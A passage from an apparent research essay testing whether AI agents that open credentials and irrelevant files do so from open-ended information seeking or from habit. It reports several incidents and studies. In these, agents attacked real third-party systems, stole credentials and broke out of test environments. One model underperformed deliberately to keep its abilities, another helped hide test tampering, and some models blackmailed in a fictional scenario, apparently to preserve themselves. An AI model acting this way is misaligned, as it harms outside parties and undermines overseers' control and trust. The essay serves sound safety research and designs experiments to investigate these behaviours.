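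All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but the amount varied widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and its failure to sell the old ones was notable only in the hardest condition. In general, the agents were worse at selling earlier purchases than at buying the right new stocks.

At first sight this looks like a means becoming an end. Further experiments suggest a simpler cause:

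- When Arike and colleagues cleared the conversation after the profit phase but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer rose with the length of that phase.
- When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. The agents were apparently copying the pattern of the conversation, and nobody would say that they had come to value random strings.

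The evidence from the random strings is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the models' original drift weren't statistically significant. Still, the two results together support pattern-matching more than a new goal as an explanation.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated some of this work with newer models. These models almost completely resisted pressure to abandon their goal over 30 quarters. But several began to drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After a long goal-switching run, most of the models that took over recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks. These models probably hadn't replaced their goal, since they could state it and act on it for new purchases.

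Goal drift research therefore shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but not that the agent has come to value the means for its own sake. The experiments also can't show whether months of training on information-heavy tasks would create a lasting interest in information, because they gave agents their goals through prompts and left the models' parameters unchanged.

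They do reveal a problem with one of the signs in the table. An agent that has opened 40 files in a run may open another after the repair because its conversation is full of file reads. A researcher could check this by clearing the conversation once the tests pass, leaving only a short note of what the agent has done. If the reading then stops, the agent was probably continuing the pattern of earlier file reads.

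### A matched-file test

The incidents also lack a baseline. To learn whether agents prefer credentials, researchers need to know how often the same agents open useless files that give no access to anything.

A matched-file test would help show whether agents gather information useful beyond the task. Every run would use the same project and date-parsing bug, with one extra file. That file would hold database credentials in half the runs and something dull, such as a list of office printers, in the other half. The two files would have the same location, format and length, and equally prominent names. Neither would help fix the bug, and the prompt would allow the agent to read anything in the project.

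Suppose the researchers do 400 runs with each file and get one of two results. All the numbers in this test are invented.

- **Small gap.** Agents open the credentials file in 30% of runs and the dull file in 28%. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 8.
- **Large gap.** Agents open the credentials file in 30% of runs and the dull file in 8%. The difference is 22 points, with an interval from about 17 to 27.

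The credentials file is equally popular in both cases, so the figure of 30% is uninformative without the comparison.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Researchers would have to estimate these probabilities before the experiment. In this table, the ratios compare open-ended information seeking with each rival:

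| Explanation | Probability of small gap | Probability of large gap | Ratio after small gap | Ratio after large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended information seeking | 0.20 | 0.80 | – | – |
| Task-bound information seeking | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Trained thoroughness | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 5.3 |
| Orientation habit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 8 |
| Prompts and software | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 8 |

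Someone who initially thinks an orientation habit is ten times as likely as open-ended seeking would start with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of seeking and multiply them by the ratio. A large gap would raise the odds to 8 to 10, so the habit would still be slightly more likely. A small gap would lower them to about 1 to 45.

If agents seek information open-endedly, the estimated chance of a small gap is still 20%, because developers train models to be careful with credentials. An agent might be drawn to the file but reluctant to open it, and the two tendencies could cancel out. Permission to read everything should reduce the reluctance but may not remove it.

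### How the large gap could mislead

The ratios depend on the credentials being irrelevant to the task. Suppose the parser writes its dates to a database. A password would let the agent test the repair on real records, so even an agent that seeks information only for the repair would have a reason to open the file. If that raises the probability of a large gap under task-bound seeking from 0.20 to 0.70, the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.1.

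Training on security exercises causes a similar problem. In many of these exercises, the agent makes progress by finding a key, so RL could teach it to open anything that looks like one. It would then do this even in a date-parsing project, with no plan to use the key. If the orientation habit included this tendency, the probability of a large gap might rise from 0.10 to 0.60, and the ratio would fall from 8 to about 1.3. With both confounds present, a gap of 22 points would be almost no evidence for open-ended seeking.

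The real incidents have the same weakness. Mythos Preview mostly searched for credentials when its task required access, and AISI's agents were doing a security exercise.

Researchers could add a file that is striking but gives no access, such as a list of salaries, to test whether agents just open whatever stands out. They could also add one describing which commands the company's monitoring records. Security exercises probably reward finding keys more often than reading about monitoring, so that training would be less likely to explain why an agent sought out both keys and monitoring details. Researchers could also compare versions of a model from before and after its security training.

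### Changing the goal and the memory

Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with different goals, so the next step is to vary the task while keeping the files the same. The agent could deploy a service that needs the database, fix the date parser, or translate a leaflet stored in the same project. An agent that seeks only what its task requires should favour the credentials only when deploying the service, while one with a wider interest in access should favour them in all three cases. However, an agent that learned to look for credentials in security training might also carry that habit into all three tasks, so this result alone would not establish a wider interest in access.

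Changing what the agent can expect to remember would help separate open-ended seeking from a learned attraction to credentials. In some runs, the prompt would say that the machine and all notes will be erased when the task ends. In others, it would say that the agent will return to the same machine for different work and keep its notes. The harness should make both statements true, and the agent should have no internet access. Erasure removes the credentials' later value, so only an agent engaged in open-ended seeking has a reason to respond to the change. If the gap were 22 points when the agent expected to return and 4 when it didn't, that would be much better evidence of open-ended seeking than a large gap alone. Gaps of 22 and 20 would suggest a learned attraction.

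Even if an agent gathers much more information when it has memory, the reason could be harmless, since it might only want to serve the same user better next time. This would be open-ended seeking, but it wouldn't show that the agent had goals of its own. A helpful agent has good reason to save the project's date formats, but much less reason to save notes on how the company monitors it.

Researchers would have to follow agents over several sessions to see what the agents do with the information they save. As an exercise for its auditors, Anthropic once trained a model to insert bugs only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. A test of only the first session could not have caught that behaviour, and it could not catch an agent that saves a password and uses it in a later session.

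## Finding the cause in edited transcripts, model internals and training records

The experiments described so far compare what agents do under different conditions. Investigators can also look for the cause of a single incident, such as an agent opening a credentials file it didn't need. They can read the reasoning the model wrote before it opened the file, or question the model at that point in the run. They can also rerun the model from there with an edited transcript, or inspect its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) calls this work model forensics. It lists ten alarming cases in which investigators later found more benign explanations, such as a model misunderstanding what the user wanted.

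In September 2026, Anthropic used all four methods to assess four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems while trying to complete their exercises.

### Reading the stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is a good source of possible explanations. If the agent in the date-parsing example wrote that the database might use an unusual date format, then opened the credentials file to check, it was probably seeking information for the task. If the agent wrote instead that the password might be useful in a later session, that would suggest open-ended information seeking.

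A model's statements about its beliefs can mislead investigators, as they did in Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents. In July, the company described those it had found by then as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation and so seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. In September, Anthropic revised this account and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements about them. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

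After the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as signs of a real system and had described 72% as part of the simulation. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model commented only when it happened to, but this difference doesn't explain why the original model so often called the evidence simulated.

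A stated reason may also have little or no effect on the action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They regenerated the models' reasoning until sentences about self-preservation no longer appeared, and the decision to blackmail hardly changed. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect.

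A model's reasoning as a whole can still steer its actions even if one of the motives it mentions has no effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. With about 90% of the transplanted reasoning in place, the model's preferred action matched that reasoning in 68.9% of cases. But if an agent remained just as likely to open the credentials file after an investigator removed its remark about a later session, that remark wouldn't explain why it opened the file.

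### Questioning the model mid-run

Investigators can question a model mid-run by cutting the transcript, adding a human message with a question, and sampling the model's answer. They can do this many times from the same point with different questions. In the date-parsing example, they could cut the transcript just before the agent opens the credentials file and ask what it expects to find there.

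A model's answers depend heavily on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation to access a real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Asked next who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real production system, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not. The follow-up may have led the model to consider something it had overlooked, or hinted at the answer the questioner wanted.

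A model can also give so many reasons for an action that its explanation doesn't show which one mattered most. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, studied Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in a scenario where editing an email to investors reveals that the company's technology supports the surveillance of an ethnic minority. When the model warned the investors, it cited several reasons. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect on its behaviour, reducing the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%, but ethics was not the reason it cited most often.

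A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?* highlights another result, from a number-guessing game in which a model could cheat by reading a file containing the answer. Kimi K2 Thinking called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when asked in the third person. Researchers could use the same comparison to study over-investigation. If an agent insists that the repair required the credentials file, but fresh copies of the agent disagree when shown the same transcript as someone else's work, the agent's explanation is probably a rationalisation.

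### Resampling from edited transcripts

Resampling means re-running a model from a chosen point in a trajectory, often after editing what it has seen. Even without edits, it can show whether a behaviour is typical. In one of the incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic resampled from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, so the apparent good judgement was unusual. A single run in which an agent leaves the credentials file closed could be just as unrepresentative.

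Edits can reveal which facts the behaviour depends on. Opus 4.7 usually accepted that its target was a real company, so Anthropic tested whether it cared more about the company being real or about having permission:

| Change to the transcript | Runs with any action against the target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
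| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Permission evidently mattered much more. Mythos 5 responded differently. Adding signs of a real system when it was about to commit to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Whatever it believed, its statements about the simulation didn't determine its actions. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output showed unambiguously that the host was on the public internet.

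An investigator could edit the date-parsing run just before the agent opens the credentials file. One version would say that the repair has nothing to do with the database, and another that the harness will erase the machine and all notes afterwards. If only the statement about the database made the agent read the file less often, the agent was probably looking for help with the repair. If only the warning about erasure did, that would suggest the agent was interested in using the file's contents later. If neither did, the agent more likely read the file out of habit, provided the edits had worked as intended.

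Aditya and Gerson found that DeepSeek's R1 deliberately underperformed on a maths test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. When they added a sentence explaining that the evaluators wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, the rate fell to 34.9%. More thorough clarifications reduced it to 4.2%. R1 had mostly misunderstood what the user wanted, but anyone who stopped after the first clarification might have concluded that it was protecting itself.

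Macar and colleagues found that handwritten edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects, apparently because models ignored or corrected sentences they wouldn't have written themselves. Sentences generated by the model and selected by the researchers for their meaning had larger effects. According to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models also refuse to continue misaligned behaviour placed in their context much more often than older ones. A new model tested on an old model's transcript could therefore seem more restrained than it would be in a run of its own.

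### Whether momentum favours habit over planning

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 kept attacking mainly because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this reminder was the last thing in the context, 55% when one turn had followed it, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

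An agent that planned each step around its task and its limits should have obeyed a reminder from three turns earlier, because the reminder was still there and still applied. The decline is evidence against careful planning. It looks more like the behavior in the goal drift experiments, where agents seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier replies. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a cruder form of copying, in which small models repeat a call they have just seen fail. Most harnesses keep the exact text of the failed call in the conversation, so a model could reproduce it without planning.

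However, momentum builds up during a run, whereas an agent would bring any habit from training to every run. The reminder results are therefore not evidence for an orientation habit or for trained thoroughness.

They also don't rule out reasoning as a cause. When the reminder was three turns old, the transcript showed the model continuing despite it, so the model might have inferred that it had already considered and dismissed the reminder. R1 did something similar in a scenario where it found a note whose writer admitted tampering with a test. It helped to hide the tampering in 46.9% of runs when the writer was an earlier instance of itself, but in only 7.4% when the writer was an employee. In its reasoning, R1 argued that it had to be consistent because it was the same model.

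Momentum also doesn't explain how the models adapted. After the unambiguous statement that the host was real, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. The internal research model always started looking for other simulated targets when Anthropic gave it only clear evidence that its surroundings were real. A model that was just repeating itself wouldn't have changed targets to get around a new obstacle. So these models seem to have flexibly pursued the aim of finishing the exercise, while momentum weakened the limits on how they pursued it.

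A version of this experiment for over-investigation would insert "read only what this repair needs" at different distances before the agent's next action. The turns in between would contain more file reads in half the runs and something else, such as test results, in the other half. If the instruction lost its effect only after more file reads, the agent was probably continuing a pattern. If it lost its effect equally in both, older instructions have less influence on the agent.

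### Inspecting activations

Activations could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph describing them, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Both gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. In 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

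Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, partly because the autoencoders' descriptions can contain made-up details. Some descriptions included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but this might only describe the text the model was writing, which was an argument that its situation was simulated.

Researchers could look at the activations just before the agent opens the credentials file and see whether they relate to the bug, to a routine check or to future access. They would need to do the same for a dull file. A difference between the two wouldn't show that the idea of access caused the read, because the name of a credentials file alone would probably bring up ideas of passwords and access, even in an agent with no use for either. Researchers would also need evidence from resampling.

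### How much "no other goals" rules out

Anthropic found no evidence that the agents coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond the assigned task. This supports the modest version of the goal-based view, but it is weaker evidence against the strong version, because almost any useful access in these cybersecurity exercises also served the task.

Anthropic trusts stated reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, but both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, which a model with a hidden goal might not do. *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind Aditya and Gerson's investigations, established that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it tends to avoid effort. The paper found no sign that the model thought it was defying the user, but couldn't confidently rule this out. Its standard of evidence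 is agreement between independent experiments, which seems right for over-investigation too.

### Whether a behaviour rises during training

A transcript can show what triggered a file read, but not why training produced a model that responds to such triggers. To investigate why, developers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If RL rewards a behaviour, even accidentally, the behaviour should usually become more common in later checkpoints.

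Anthropic applied this test to biased reasoning. It searched the training episodes of five models for mild cases, in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The rate fell from 3.4% early in RL to 2.0% late for Mythos 5. It also fell for Mythos Preview and stayed roughly flat for the other three. In separate stress tests, scored from 1 to 10 (most biased), Claude Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 over RL. Anthropic concluded that its training environments don't directly encourage biased reasoning, though it found no single root cause.

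A flat or falling rate doesn't rule out training as the cause. The behaviour may have taken hold before the first checkpoint, and Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild cases in training relate to what Mythos 5 did in the incident. Rewards for one behaviour can also encourage a different one that the search didn't cover.

The same test gives a different result for reading. In the studies by Ye and Du and their colleagues, agents looked at more of the project before their first edit as RL went on. RL is therefore more likely to have caused heavy reading than biased reasoning, although some of the extra reading was probably useful.

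Training records can also show a behaviour spreading to tasks where it makes no sense. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one. The model had apparently picked this up in environments where the prompt did include a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A habit of surveying the project first would spread in much the same way, from unfamiliar projects where it helps to simple bugs where it doesn't.

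### Training on 80 hackable environments

Comparing checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed, but researchers have to change the training to find out why. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that were all vulnerable to reward hacking, meaning the model could score well without doing the task as intended.

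The resulting model broke out of simulated test environments, stole credentials and attacked third-party systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, the trained model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the company's production models attacked in any run.

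This is good evidence that training can produce reckless task pursuit. It is less clear how much of the change came from flaws in the environments, because the earlier checkpoint had also had less RL overall. A better control would be the same checkpoint after an equal amount of training on sound environments. The production models partly serve as that control, since they had extensive RL and didn't attack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) reports a milder outcome, so the effect may also depend on the model and the tasks. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

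Qi and colleagues' model would steal a key to raise its score, but they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. It also seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader. This is some evidence against the idea that reckless task pursuit soon grows into open-ended information seeking.

The experiment also suggests that an agent might read too much because it is trying to learn how its work will be scored. OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. An agent with this motive would likely read test files and scoring scripts but ignore credentials that can't affect its score.

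### A training study of over-investigation

Nobody has yet run the equivalent study for over-investigation. It would begin by giving several checkpoints, including one from before RL, the same easy bugs under a neutral prompt. Researchers would count the irrelevant files each checkpoint opened after correctly identifying the fault. If the pre-RL checkpoint opened as many as the final model, the model probably learned the behaviour before RL, perhaps by imitating other agents' trajectories.

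Next, researchers would train three copies of one checkpoint in different ways. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5, when it trained a second version from a checkpoint midway through RL with more environments designed to teach appropriate limits. That version averaged about 2.8 on the biased-reasoning scale, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. For over-investigation, the explanations predict different results:

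| Further training | Orientation habit | Trained thoroughness | Reading to complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Surveys every project first | Makes extra checks in all kinds of work | Reads what seems useful |
| Ordinary tasks with a price on surplus reads | Surveys less, even after the price ends | Checks less, even after the price ends | Reads less until it learns that the price has ended |
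| Other tasks instead of coding | Surveys projects less | Still makes extra checks | Still reads what seems useful |

All three copies should get the same amount of training, and researchers should train each kind several times in case one copy picks up a habit by chance. The penalty should depend on how much text the agent reads, because an agent penalized per command could print a whole folder with one command.

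The copy trained without the coding environments would be worse at programming, so it might read more just because it understood less. Testing only on bugs that all three copies solve easily would reduce this problem. The tests should also include other work, such as reconciling invoices, and a choice between credentials and a dull file that is equally useless. If the copies that never trained on coding or security exercises still preferred the credentials, a habit learned from such exercises would be a less likely explanation.

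Outside researchers could try this on open models, but only developers can do it with the strongest ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes METR's proposal that outsiders investigate whether specific RL runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour. These investigators would need to run the models themselves and see complete transcripts. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

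### What the ape-language research warns against

Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having unclear theories, and describing models with mentalistic words such as "pretend" and "understand". Each criticism applies to at least one side of the argument about over-investigation.

The goal-based view has some memorable cases, such as the agents that left instructions for later agents. These cases show that agents can behave this way, but not how often or why. Ape research had a similar problem. Washoe, a chimpanzee, famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce such an apt combination by chance. The habit view depends less on anecdotes because researchers counted actions in the training studies.

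Missing controls are a problem for both sides. Summerfield and colleagues argue that perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline, since a system with some randomness will deviate from it without any bad intent. Nobody has yet run the matched-file test that the goal-based view depends on, or checked whether agents also come to read more during RL on tasks where reading is useless.

The criticism about theory also applies to both views. A defender of the goal-based view can call any restraint an aversion, and a defender of the habit view can attribute any pattern of reading to a learned routine. Each needs to specify the goal or routine before seeing the results.

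The warning about mentalistic language, usually directed at people who see sinister motives, applies just as much to reassuring accounts, as Anthropic's July explanation shows. "Claude believed it was in a simulation" is a claim about a mental state, and it turned out to have weak support. Calling an agent confused or merely careful also requires evidence. One solution is to tie such words to predictions. For example, an agent "wants access" if it keeps choosing credentials even when the task, the prompt and the other files change.

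Summerfield and colleagues also cite the principle that researchers shouldn't assume complex mental processes where a simpler explanation is available. This favours habit as the explanation as long as one or two habits can account for what agents read. If researchers needed one habit to explain the interest in credentials, another for the interest in notes about monitoring and a third for saving both, a single goal might be the simpler explanation.

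The paper warns that people who worry about AI may be too quick to see rogue behaviour, while a company investigating its own model has an incentive to find a harmless explanation. It suggests adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Before training begins, the two sides could agree which files count as surplus and record how many they expect each copy of the model to open.
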